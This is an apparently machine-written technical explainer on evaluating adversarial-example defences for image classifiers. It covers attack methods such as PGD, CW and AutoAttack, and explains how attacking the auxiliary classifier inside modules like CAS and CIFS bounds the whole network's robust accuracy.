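# Testing a defence's added module on its own: what an attack on one component shows about the whole network

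## Adversarial examples and defences that add a module

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Image classification is the best-studied case. A photograph of a cat with a faint pattern of noise over it still looks like a cat to a person, but a neural network may label it a dog. One family of defences inserts a small component, called an added module, into an existing network (the backbone) to clean up the numbers that pass through it. Some of these modules contain a miniature classifier that guesses the image's class, and the module uses that guess to decide which internal signals to keep. An evaluator can attack both the module's guess and the final prediction that a user receives from the network's last layer, but a good result on the module's guess may not carry over to the final prediction.

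### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what kind of attacker the defence should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In most work on added modules, the attacker's goal is to make the network predict any class other than the correct one.

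The capability is a limit on how far the attacker may change the image. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The usual limit lets the attacker change each number by at most 8. Researchers write this as 8/255 because networks usually receive the values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The limit applies to the largest single change (the L∞ norm), so the attacker may alter all 3,072 values at once. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack within the limit.

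The usual assumption is that the attacker has white-box access, meaning knowledge of the network's architecture, its weights and the full details of the defence. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a designer should never count on the method staying secret.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues that changes of 8 in 255 are enough to do damage because many tiny changes add up. Suppose a crude classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values by a weight, sums the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero. Every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and a cat picture scores 0.6. The attacker lowers each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only about 0.0003, but together they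 lower it by 0.96, to −0.36, so the classifier no longer outputs "cat". Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02. In general, the shift from the attack is the limit on each change times the average weight size times the number of inputs, so for a fixed limit it grows with the size of the image.

### How attacks search

A deep network is not a single weighted sum, so an attacker needs a way to find which changes to the input do harm. The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Cross-entropy loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. It is about 0.1 when p is 90% and 2.3 when p is 10%. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise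 it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows whether to increase or decrease each one.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step of the full permitted size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true class and L the loss. FGSM is cheap, but it trusts the gradient at the starting point all the way to the edge of the permitted region. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. Its update is

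xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π stands for projection: any value that has strayed beyond the limit goes back to the nearest permitted one. The search usually begins at a random point inside the limit, and a number after the name counts the steps, as in PGD-20. The extra steps matter. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks scored 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD-20.

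PGD can maximise any loss, and cross-entropy is not always a good choice. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven attack objectives and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Their preferred objective uses the logits directly. When the attack can aim for any wrong class, the Carlini–Wagner margin loss is the largest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. It is negative when the network classifies the input correctly and positive when it misclassifies it. Carlini and Wagner originally searched for the smallest perturbation that would succeed, but defence papers now commonly use PGD to maximise the margin loss within a fixed perturbation limit and call the resulting attack CW or CW∞.

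The choice of loss can decide the result of a test. Suppose a network's logits for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is the true one. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes none of the network's decisions, but it brings the probability of the true class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy almost vanishes. The margin loss still has a usable gradient. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published CIFAR-10 defence in roughly this condition. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD failed until they divided the logits by a constant.

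To avoid evaluations that depend on such accidents, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a margin-like loss that is unaffected by rescaling the logits. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that uses only repeated queries to the model. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published models and lowered robust accuracy by over 10% for 13 of them. They rightly propose it only as a minimal test for a new defence, because a failed attack shows only that this particular search found nothing. Carlini and Wagner note that attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and that a weak attack gives a bound too loose to be useful.

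### Training on attacked images

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, often shortened to AT. The training program attacks the network as it learns, and fits the weights to the attacked images:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights θ. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on FGSM examples, but Mądry and colleagues found that with larger perturbation limits a network could fit those one-step examples and remain defenceless against PGD. For CIFAR-10, they instead trained on examples made with seven PGD steps. Papers on added modules often use two variants of this training, TRADES and MART. TRADES adds a penalty for any gap between the predictions on a clean image and on its attacked copy, while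 MART puts more weight on images for which the network gives the true class a low probability.

Designers generally train an added module together with one of these adversarial training methods and do not offer it as a replacement. The relevant figure is therefore the gain over adversarial training alone, which is usually a few percentage points. An attack that is slightly too weak could account for a gain of that size.

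### Why correct features inside the network

A convolutional network slides many small filters across an image. Each filter responds to some pattern, and its responses at all positions form a grid of numbers called a feature map, or channel. The filters of the next layer slide over all the channels together. ResNet-18, the backbone in many of the experiments on added modules, has 512 channels after its last convolutional layer. It averages each channel to a single number, and a final linear layer computes class scores from weighted sums of these 512 numbers.

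The perturbation limit applies only to the pixels. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) describe how the disturbance grows from layer to layer until spurious responses overwhelm the true ones. In one of their examples, the attacked network mistakes a digital clock for a space heater. The feature map for the clean image is active mostly around the meaningful content, while the map for the attacked image is active all over. They concede that this noise is easy to see but hard to measure, because adding a block to a network changes the scale of all its features. Still, if the damage builds up across layers, it makes sense to intervene inside the network.

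Two papers from 2021 looked for damage in whole channels rather than at positions within a map. Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, compared clean and attacked images in the layer just before the output. Attacked images produced stronger responses overall and spread them more evenly across channels, including channels that clean images of the same class rarely activate. Adversarial training largely corrected the strength of the responses but did less to correct their spread. Roughly channels 350 to 500, in order of how often clean images activate them, still responded to attacked images. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *CIFS*, call a channel negatively relevant if raising its activation does not raise the score of the class in question. They found many such channels over-active under attack, even after adversarial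 training.

A defence could turn those channels down, but which channels are harmful depends on the class. For example, a channel that counts as evidence against "cat" may be needed to recognise "truck". Because the class is unknown at test time, both papers use an auxiliary classifier, or probe, a small classifier inside the module that predicts the class from the features available at that point.

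### A short history of inserted modules

This line of defences begins with the denoising blocks of Xie and colleagues (2019), which smooth feature maps at several depths of the network and don't need to guess the class. Bai and colleagues introduced CAS (Channel-wise Activation Suppressing) in 2021, and CIFS (Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection) followed. Its designers took the idea of an auxiliary classifier from CAS but doubted that CAS suppressed the right channels. *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) objects to suppression itself because the corrupted activations still hold useful cues. Its module, FSR, tries to repair those activations instead. EMFF (2025) estimates how uncertain the features are at several layers and uses the estimates to refine them. FTA2C (2026) extends the idea of repair by aligning the features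 of clean and attacked images more closely. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces A3, which rescales activations and, during training, also produces a deliberately worsened version for the network to learn to avoid.

According to Gonçalves and colleagues, designers now expect such a module to fit different backbones, add little overhead, raise robust accuracy and stay differentiable. Differentiability became a requirement after many defences looked strong only because attacks on them had stopped making progress.

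### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

This failure is called gradient masking. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a defence masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. Those examples still exist, but PGD moves in the wrong direction or does not move at all. The over-scaled logits that stopped PGD in Croce and Hein's test are one instance of masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on some form of masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They also consider it a warning sign if a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, or an attack still fails on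 some images after the limit on the perturbation is removed.

Components placed inside a network can easily cause masking. For example, the defence k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest values in each layer, so a tiny change to the image can change which values are kept and make the output jump. When Bai and colleagues tested it alongside CAS, its accuracy was 50.72% under PGD-20 but 16.72% under an averaged form of PGD that handles such jumps better.

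The averaged attack is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with full knowledge of the defence. Running standard attacks at their default settings does not count, and Carlini and colleagues regard an evaluation without a serious adaptive attempt as fundamentally flawed. The attempt also has to be a good one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the published defences they examined, using tools already in the literature, even though almost all of those defences came with adaptive evaluations. Two of their recommendations apply directly to added modules: attacking the whole defence if all of it is differentiable, and looking for the one or two parts whose failure would be enough to defeat it, because targeting those can make an attack both simpler and stronger.

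The auxiliary classifier in CAS is an obvious candidate for such a part. During training, the module uses the true label to choose which channels to keep, but at test time it uses the class that its own classifier predicts from features the attacker has already disturbed. Bai and colleagues raised the concerns that the module might not itself be robust and that its misclassifications might affect the network's final result.

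## How a module's own guess steers the network

A wrong guess inside a module matters only if the later layers depend on it. They do in CAS and CIFS, where the guess sets a multiplier for every channel and the later layers receive the multiplied channels. FSR also contains a small classifier but uses it only during training, and A3 has no classifier.

### CAS step by step

Bai and colleagues place CAS after one of the backbone's activation layers, usually a late one. The output of that layer consists of N channels, each a grid of H by W numbers, and f(i, u, v) stands for the value of channel i at position (u, v). The module first averages each channel over its grid:

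a(i) = (1/HW) · Σ f(i, u, v), summed over all positions

It passes the N averages to its auxiliary classifier, which is a single linear layer. The weights of this layer form a table M with one row per channel and one column per class. With 512 channels and ten classes, that makes 5,120 weights. The score for class c is

s(c) = Σ a(i) · M(i, c), summed over all channels

The softmax of these scores gives the module's class probabilities p̂, and the class with the highest score is its guess, ŷ.

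Up to this point the module is an ordinary classifier with no influence on the rest of the network. The influence comes from a second use of the same weights. If M(i, c) is large, activity in channel i counts strongly towards class c, and CAS treats that weight as the channel's importance for the class. It takes one column of the table and multiplies every value in each channel by the matching entry:

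in training: f̃(i) = f(i) · M(i, y)

in testing: f̃(i) = f(i) · M(i, ŷ)

Here y is the true class. The adjusted channels f̃ then go on to the next layer.

The multiplier is the raw weight, and the formula doesn't restrict it to between 0 and 1. A weight near zero shrinks a channel's values to almost nothing, a weight of 2 doubles them, and a negative weight reverses their sign. The word "suppressing" in the module's name describes what training tends to produce, not a constraint built into the module.

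The formulas also suggest that the multiplication favours whichever class the module has guessed. Suppose CAS sits after the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, so that only averaging and one linear layer follow. If W(i, c) are the weights of that final layer, the final score for class c is

Σ a(i) · M(i, ŷ) · W(i, c)

Suppose the final layer has learned the same weights as the module. The guessed class then scores Σ a(i) · M(i, ŷ)². Every term in this sum is zero or positive, because the averages come from a layer that outputs no negative values, while the sums for the other classes can contain negative terms. A real final layer may not match the module's weights, so we can't tell from the formulas alone how strongly the guess steers the network.

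### A wrong guess in a small example

A hypothetical network has three channels, which respond to ears, wheels and shadows, and two classes, cat and truck. An attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the wheel channel is far more active than it should be.

| | Ears | Wheels | Shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel averages, attacked cat | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Module's cat column | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
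| Module's truck column | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Final layer's cat weights | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final layer's truck weights | 0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The module's score for cat is 1.5 × 1.0 + 1.4 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 1.98. Its score for truck is 0.30 + 1.40 + 0.40 = 2.10, so it narrowly guesses truck. It therefore multiplies the channels by the truck column, which gives 0.30 for ears, 1.40 for wheels and 0.40 for shadow. The final layer then computes 0.50 for cat and 1.48 for truck, so the network outputs "truck".

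With the cat column, the adjusted channels would have been 1.50, 0.28 and 0.20, and cat would have won by 1.60 to 0.32. Without any multiplication, the final layer would still have chosen cat, by 2.00 to 1.60. The module changed a correct answer to a wrong one and turned a near tie in its own scores into a wide margin in the final scores.

Later layers can recover from a wrong column's choice of channels if enough of the right evidence gets through and they weight it heavily enough. For example, if the final layer gave ears a weight of 6 for cat, cat would score 2.00 and win despite the truck column.

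The example also shows that CAS's output can change abruptly. If the wheel average were 1.2 instead of 1.4, the module would guess cat by 1.94 to 1.90, and cat would win the final comparison by 1.60 to 0.28. The small rise from 1.2 to 1.4 reverses the result because it switches the column. Unless the module's scores are exactly tied, a tiny change to the pixels doesn't change the guess, so the gradient of the final loss is computed with the chosen column fixed. An attacker can use this gradient to worsen the final prediction under that column, but it doesn't directly indicate how to switch to a worse one. The attacker can get that information from the gradient of the module's own loss.

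### True labels in training, guesses in testing

Bai and colleagues train the backbone and the module together. For each batch of images, the training program uses PGD to make attacked copies. It computes the module's loss from the channel averages, multiplies the channels by the true class's column, runs the remaining layers and computes the final loss. Then it updates all the weights at once. The combined loss, which is also the loss that PGD tries to raise when it makes the attacked copies, is

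L = CE(p, y) + (β/S) · Σ CE(p̂ₛ, y), summed over the S modules

CE is the cross-entropy loss, p is the final prediction, p̂ₛ is the prediction of module s, and β sets the weight of the modules' predictions. Bai and colleagues attach CAS to the last two convolutional layers of a WideResNet, with β = 2, and to the last three of VGG16, with β = 3. In both cases, each module's prediction has the same weight as the final prediction.

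The versions of CAS for other training methods also apply each method's loss terms to the module. TRADES+CAS trains the module with both TRADES terms, the cross-entropy on clean images and the gap penalty. The module therefore learns the true class directly only from clean images, while the penalty pulls its guess on the attacked copy towards its guess on the clean one. MART+CAS does the same with MART's two terms.

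Two losses train the table M. The module's own loss pushes it towards weights that classify well. The final loss also affects it, because the column for y multiplies the channels on their way to the output. The best weights for classifying may not be the best multipliers, so training has to find a compromise.

In training, the true label determines the column, so a wrong guess raises the module's loss but cannot affect the final prediction. The final loss therefore does not penalise the damage that a wrong column would do. The later layers also get no practice in recovering from a wrong column, because every feature map they receive in training carries the multipliers for the correct class. Since the multipliers differ by class, they give the later layers a hint about the true label, which those layers can learn to rely on as well as on the attacked image. At test time, the multipliers reflect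 only the module's guess.

How much this matters depends on how often the guess is wrong. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks still misclassify around half of strongly attacked images. If the auxiliary classifier does no better, the situation missing from training arises for about half of them. Training on the module's own guesses would remove the mismatch, but early in training those guesses, and therefore the multipliers, would be close to random.

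### CIFS and its probe

CIFS follows the same plan but measures a channel's importance differently. In the slides for their conference talk, Yan and colleagues define a channel's relevance to a class as how fast the class's score rises when you add the same tiny amount to every position in the channel. Channels where this rate is zero or below are negatively relevant.

Yan and colleagues decided against calculating each channel's relevance with the network's real later layers, which produce the final score, because this would complicate training. The relevance is a gradient, and the network would have to compute it on every forward pass to adjust the channels. Training takes the gradient of everything in the forward pass, so it would need gradients of gradients. With CIFS at two depths, the later layers that the first module differentiates also contain a second module that computes its own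 gradients. Training would then involve at least third-order derivatives, which Yan and colleagues expect to make it less stable.

They therefore attach a probe, a small network that stands in for the later layers. It takes the features z at that depth and makes a raw prediction, a score for every class. The relevance of channel i is

g(i) = ∂/∂δ(i) of Σ A(z + δ)(c), summed over the top-k classes c, at δ = 0

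where A is the probe and δ(i) is the amount added throughout channel i. Since the probe contains no CIFS modules, the chain of derivatives stays short. The price is that the relevances describe the probe and not the layers that actually follow. If the two use the features differently, CIFS will promote channels that suit the probe.

The sum runs over the k classes with the highest scores, where k is usually 2. Attacks often push images into a similar class, such as dog for cat, and the true class then tends to rank second. Including it may keep its channels from being suppressed when the top guess is wrong, though the final prediction may still be wrong.

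If the probe is a single linear layer acting on channel averages, as in CAS, adding δ(i) throughout channel i raises its average by δ(i) and the score for class c by M(i, c) · δ(i). The relevance of channel i is therefore the sum of M(i, c) over the top-k classes. With k = 1, the relevances form the column of M that CAS would select. With k = 2 and ten classes, there are 45 pairs, so the module can apply only 45 different sets of multipliers, compared with ten for CAS. If the probe has a hidden layer, the relevances also vary between images with the same top-k classes. Yan and colleagues modify the last two blocks of ResNet-18. They use a linear probe in the last block and a two-layer probe in the one before, where a linear layer cannot separate the classes well.

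CIFS doesn't multiply the channels by the relevances directly. It first converts them into a mask, a set of non-negative multipliers, using one of three functions:

- sigmoid: m(i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · g(i)))
- softplus: m(i) = (1/α) · log(1 + exp(α · g(i)))
- softmax: m(i) = exp(g(i)/T) / Σ exp(g(j)/T), summed over all channels j

For three channels with relevances of 2, 0.5 and −1, the settings that Yan and colleagues used give these multipliers:

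| Relevance | Sigmoid (α = 10) | Softplus (α = 5) | Softmax (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The sigmoid leaves helpful channels alone and removes harmful ones. Softplus also removes the harmful ones, but scales the others in proportion to their relevance. Yan and colleagues chose softmax for their main experiments. Its multipliers always sum to 1, so one highly relevant channel reduces the weight of all the others. Unlike in CAS, no multiplier can be negative.

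The training loss is again a weighted sum of cross-entropies, divided by 1 + β so that the weights add up to 1. Yan and colleagues set β to the number of modules, so with two modules the final prediction and the two raw predictions each get a weight of one third. They argue that β must be large enough to make the raw predictions reliable, since every later decision depends on the channels that the module lets through.

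CIFS also uses the true label in training, but less completely than CAS. It replaces only the probe's top guess with the true class and keeps the other top-k classes. Suppose the probe ranks an attacked cat as dog first and deer second. The mask then comes from cat and deer in training but from dog and deer at test time, when it gives no support to the channels for cat. Training and testing therefore still differ, although the later layers of CIFS are trained with masks based partly on a wrong class.

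### A guess from the network itself

A guess can steer a network without an auxiliary classifier. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) first rank the neurons in one late layer of a trained network by their importance to each class, for example by switching off one neuron at a time and recording how far the class's score falls on average. They then run the network twice on each image. The first run produces class probabilities. The second run multiplies each neuron's activation by the total probability of the classes for which that neuron ranks among the k most important. A low softmax temperature makes the probabilities nearly all-or-nothing, so this mask mostly keeps the neurons important to a single class. The mask still varies smoothly with the probabilities, so gradients can flow from the second run back into the first, unlike in CAS, where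 the hard choice of column blocks them.

Kulkarni and Weng call the dependence on the first guess "an obvious limitation". An attack that already fools the original network will produce a wrong first guess, and masking then does not improve robustness. To make the guess harder to corrupt, they average the first run over several copies of the image with random noise added.

A wrong guess may do more harm in CAS than in Kulkarni and Weng's method. Without the added noise, the first guess in their method is the original network's own answer, so a wrong guess means that network was already wrong. The classifier in CAS has its own weights and can misclassify an image that the final layer would have got right, as in the cat and truck example.

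### FSR corrects features without a guess

FSR has an auxiliary classifier as well, so a diagram of it can look much like CAS. Kim and colleagues use a separate convolutional network, the Separation Net, to give every single activation a robustness score r. A high score means that the activation should help the network classify correctly even under attack. The module turns the scores into a mask m between 0 and 1 with a formula that includes random noise during training. At test time Kim and colleagues fix the two noise terms at the same value, so they cancel, and the formula reduces to

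m = 1 / (1 + exp(−r/τ))

The Separation Net uses τ = 0.1, which makes its curve the same as the CIFS sigmoid with α = 10. But CIFS derives the number inside the exponential from a classifier's top guesses, while the Separation Net computes it directly from the features.

The module then splits the features f into a robust part, m · f, and a non-robust part, (1 − m) · f. A second network, the Recalibration Net R, computes a correction for the non-robust part, and the module adds everything back together. Since the two parts sum to the original features, the output simplifies to

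f̃ = f + (1 − m) · R((1 − m) · f)

FSR passes on the original features plus a correction, which is largest where the robustness scores are low. This formula does not include a class prediction.

The auxiliary classifier appears only in the training losses. One loss trains it to predict the true class from the robust part, and to predict the wrong class to which the full network assigns the highest probability from the non-robust part. This teaches the Separation Net which activations to put in each part. Another loss trains the same classifier to predict the true class from the corrected non-robust part, which teaches the Recalibration Net what to correct. Both losses are averaged over the inserted modules and added to the ordinary training loss. The true label affects the weights of the two networks but is never an input to the features, so FSR does not switch from true to guessed labels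 as CAS does.

Kim and colleagues draw the same contrast. They say CAS and CIFS do well against the CW attack because these methods use classifier weights or score gradients to alter the features, which widens the margin between classes. They note that FSR does not use classifier weights or score gradients this way.

### A3 rescales channels without a classifier

A3 starts with channel averages, as CAS does, but multiplies them by an N-by-N matrix instead of a table with one column per class. The result is one number per channel, which the module turns into a mask with the same kind of formula as FSR. Gonçalves and colleagues then compare the total size of all activations, s₁, with the total size of those in the channels that the mask marks, s₂:

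q = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

In attenuation mode, the only mode in use at test time, the output for channel i is

z(i) · [1 − q · m(i) − (1 − q) · (1 − m(i))]

A fully marked channel, with m(i) = 1, keeps a share 1 − q of its activation, and an unmarked one keeps a share q. If all activations sum to 1,000 and the marked channels account for 500 of that, q is about 0.90, so marked channels keep 10% of their activation and unmarked ones keep 90%. If the marked channels account for only 50 of the 1,000, q is about 0.57, so marked channels keep 43% and unmarked ones keep 57%. In both cases, the mask marks the channels to turn down. An ablation by Gonçalves and colleagues fits this reading. Accuracy on clean images falls to 32.40% when only the marked channels remain and is 85.04% when only the unmarked ones do.

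Flipping the sign turns attenuation into amplification, which A3 uses only in training. There, the network makes a final prediction in each mode. A ranking loss penalises the network when the attenuated prediction on an attacked image has a higher cross-entropy than the amplified one. A contrastive loss pulls the attenuated logits for the attacked image towards those for the clean image and away from the amplified ones. Both losses use the output of the network's last layer, so A3 learns its mask without making a class prediction inside the module.

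### What a failure means in each design

CAS and CIFS use a module's own class prediction at test time. If the module misclassifies the image, the error changes the features that every later layer receives. An attacker can use the cross-entropy of the module's prediction as the objective and count how often the prediction is wrong.

FSR's classifier is a head used only during training. Deleting it afterwards would leave every output of the network unchanged, so its mistakes cannot affect the final prediction. FSR can still fail at test time if its two remaining networks score or correct the features badly. An attacker could use the classifier's loss as a rough guide to such failures, but high classifier accuracy on attacked images would not rule them out.

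A3 makes no guess of its own, so it can fail only by producing a bad mask, and an attack on it needs an objective other than a wrong guess. An attacker could push the mask for the attacked image as far as possible from the mask for the clean one, or maximise the final loss, whose gradient passes through the mask because A3 is differentiable. The distance between two masks has no natural threshold for a successful attack, so A3 has no module accuracy comparable to that of CAS.

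Whether the auxiliary classifier's errors reach the final prediction depends on how the network uses the classifier. Bai and colleagues trained a version of CAS with the same auxiliary classifier and loss but without the multiplication. Removing the multiplication leaves a backbone with a head used only in training, so the head's errors can no longer reach the final prediction.

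## What "the module is robust" can mean

With the multiplication in place, a CAS network makes two predictions for every image: the module's guess and the final prediction. Bai and colleagues conclude from their attacks that the module is "robust by itself". This could mean that an attacker can rarely change the module's guess, or that an attacker who concentrates on the module can rarely change the final prediction. A network can have either property without the other.

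### The attack target and the readout

The attack target is the output whose loss the attacker tries to raise when searching for a perturbation. The readout is the output the evaluator checks to see whether the attack worked. An ordinary classifier has only one output, so the two are the same and don't need to be stated separately. An added module that makes its own prediction provides a second output, so the attack target and the readout become separate choices.

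The target can be the module's loss, the final loss or a weighted sum of both. For a network with one module, the weighted sum is

L_atk = 1/(1 + β_atk) · CE(p, y) + β_atk/(1 + β_atk) · CE(p̂, y)

where p is the final prediction and p̂ is the module's. This is the training loss of CIFS, except that the attacker replaces the designer's weight β with a weight β_atk of their own choosing. At β_atk = 0 the attack ignores the module's loss, and at β_atk = 1 it gives both losses equal weight. As β_atk grows without limit, it becomes a module-only attack. With two possible readouts, there are six combinations:

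| Attack target | Read at the module | Read at the final prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Module's loss | How often the module guesses correctly when the attacker works directly against it | How often the user gets the right answer when the attacker works only against the module |
| Final loss | How often the module guesses correctly when the attacker works only against the final prediction | How often the user gets the right answer under the standard attack on a classifier |
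| Joint loss | How often the module guesses correctly when the attacker works against both outputs | How often the user gets the right answer when the attacker works against both outputs |

Only the right-hand column concerns the answer a user receives, but the left-hand column helps with diagnosis. For example, if an attack on the final loss ruins the final prediction but leaves most of the module's guesses correct, the damage can't come from wrong guesses, and a more robust module classifier would do little to prevent it.

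A results table should therefore show both which prediction was attacked and which was read. Yan and colleagues do this in one of their tables, where the heading "CIFS/Final" means that the attack targeted the module's prediction and the result was read from the final prediction. Bai and colleagues' table of attacks on the CAS module shows only which prediction was attacked.

### What an attack can establish

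To compare the two readouts, we need a definition of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack. Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, define true robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs that withstand every perturbation within the limit. Their definition concerns a network's only output, but it works equally well for each of the two outputs here:

- R_A is the share of test images for which no permitted perturbation makes the module's guess wrong.
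- R_F is the share of test images for which no permitted perturbation makes the final prediction wrong.

Both count an image as a failure if the output is already wrong without any perturbation.

Nobody can compute these values by trying every possible image. If an attacker may change each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 in either direction, each number has up to 17 possible values, and the count of possible images has thousands of digits. An attack tests only a tiny fraction of them and returns one perturbed image for each original.

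Suppose an attack on 100 images leaves the module's guess correct on 60. The other 40 don't count towards R_A, because the attack found a perturbation that makes the module guess wrong on each of them. The 60 may not all count either. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *New CleverHans Feature* that a different attack might fool the model on an example where the first one failed. The measured 60% is therefore an upper bound, and R_A could be anything from 0 to 60%.

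This argument doesn't depend on which loss the attacker used. Suppose an evaluator runs the same 100 perturbed images through the whole network and 70 of the final predictions are correct. Then R_F is at most 70%, even though the attacker never tried to change the final prediction. The readout determines which true value the figure bounds, and the attack's target affects only how close the bound is to that value. A module-only attack scored on the final prediction is therefore a valid test of the whole network, though it may be a weak one.

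The same attack provides no bound on R_F if its success is measured by the module's guess. That guess and the gradient of the module's loss depend only on the layers up to and including the module. The attack would therefore give the same result on any two networks that share those layers, whatever their values of R_F.

A lower bound requires verification, which proves for individual images that no permitted perturbation can succeed. Maleki and colleagues describe a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has a robust accuracy of at most 48%. One verification method certified 14% of the images, another certified 22%, and the two applied in sequence certified 36%, so the true robust accuracy lies between 36% and 48%. The two kinds of bound can also be used to check each other. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing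 Loss* (2025), accuracy under AutoAttack is higher than certified accuracy at every perturbation limit, as it must be if the certificates are correct. Bai and colleagues test their module only with attacks, as do Yan and colleagues, so all their robust accuracies are upper bounds.

Such bounds can be far from the true value even for a network with a single output. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compares attacks on an adversarially trained MNIST classifier, and PGD gives an upper bound over 22 percentage points higher than the paper's own attack does.

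### How the target affects the bound

Multi-exit networks provide a direct measurement of how much the target matters. Such a network has several classifiers at different depths, called exits, so that it can answer early when time is short. *NEO-KD* (2023) reports attacks on every exit of a seven-exit network, with success counted at every exit. The network had undergone adversarial training on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The test used only images that all seven exits classified correctly before the attack, and PGD with 50 steps. These are some of the success rates:

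| Exit attacked | Success at exit 1 | Success at exit 6 | Success at exit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit 1 | 81.55% | 12.59% | 12.89% |
| Exit 6 | 19.86% | 76.84% | 41.66% |
| Exit 7 | 16.38% | 35.59% | 80.03% |

If an evaluator attacks exit 1 and measures accuracy at exit 7, exit 7 still classifies 87.11% of the images correctly. A direct attack on exit 7 reduces this to 19.97%. Both figures are valid upper bounds on exit 7's robust accuracy, but the first is so loose that it is almost useless.

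The bound is tighter when the two outputs are closer together. An attack on exit 6 succeeds at exit 7 about three times as often as an attack on exit 1. The bound is also tighter when training makes the outputs agree. In another version of the network, trained to match its earlier exits to the last one, the average success rate of attacks at exits other than their target rose from 23.68% to 33.36%.

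The comparison with CAS is imperfect because an early exit's prediction doesn't change the features that later layers receive. The CAS module's prediction does, so a perturbation that makes it wrong can also affect the final prediction through those features. The success rates for multi-exit networks show how large the gap between targets can be, but we can't use them to estimate its size for CAS.

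The target can matter just as much when the readout stays the same. In *Triple Wins*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020) study networks that answer at the first exit whose prediction is confident enough. They trained one MNIST network to resist attacks on its last output only. Its accuracy was 98.14% under an attack on the second side exit, but 60.50% under an attack on the first. They point out that a network with K side exits has at least K + 3 different robust accuracies, even with a single search method such as PGD. There is one for each of the K + 1 outputs as a target, one for the average of all the losses, and one for an attack that tries each output separately and keeps the perturbation with the highest average loss. Their version of ResNet-38, a CIFAR-10 network with six side exits, therefore has at least nine. They report the lowest, which is the right choice because all of them are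 upper bounds on the same quantity.

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values mean a stronger attack. If a loss isn't consistent, an attack may fail even when its optimiser always finds the highest possible loss. The module's margin loss is consistent for the module's readout because it is positive exactly when the readout's guess is wrong, so an attack that always maximised it would measure R_A exactly. It isn't consistent for the final readout, because the perturbation that maximises it may leave the final prediction correct even when another perturbation would change that prediction. A joint loss has a similar weakness, since a large increase in the module's loss can outweigh a small decrease in the final layer's loss.

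A perfect optimiser should therefore attack the margin loss of the final prediction to measure R_F. But real optimisers depend on gradients, and in CAS the gradient of the final loss doesn't show how to make the module select a different column. An attack on the module's loss or the joint loss may find perturbations that an attack on the final loss misses. We can't know in advance which loss will give the lowest final accuracy, so an evaluator should try all three.

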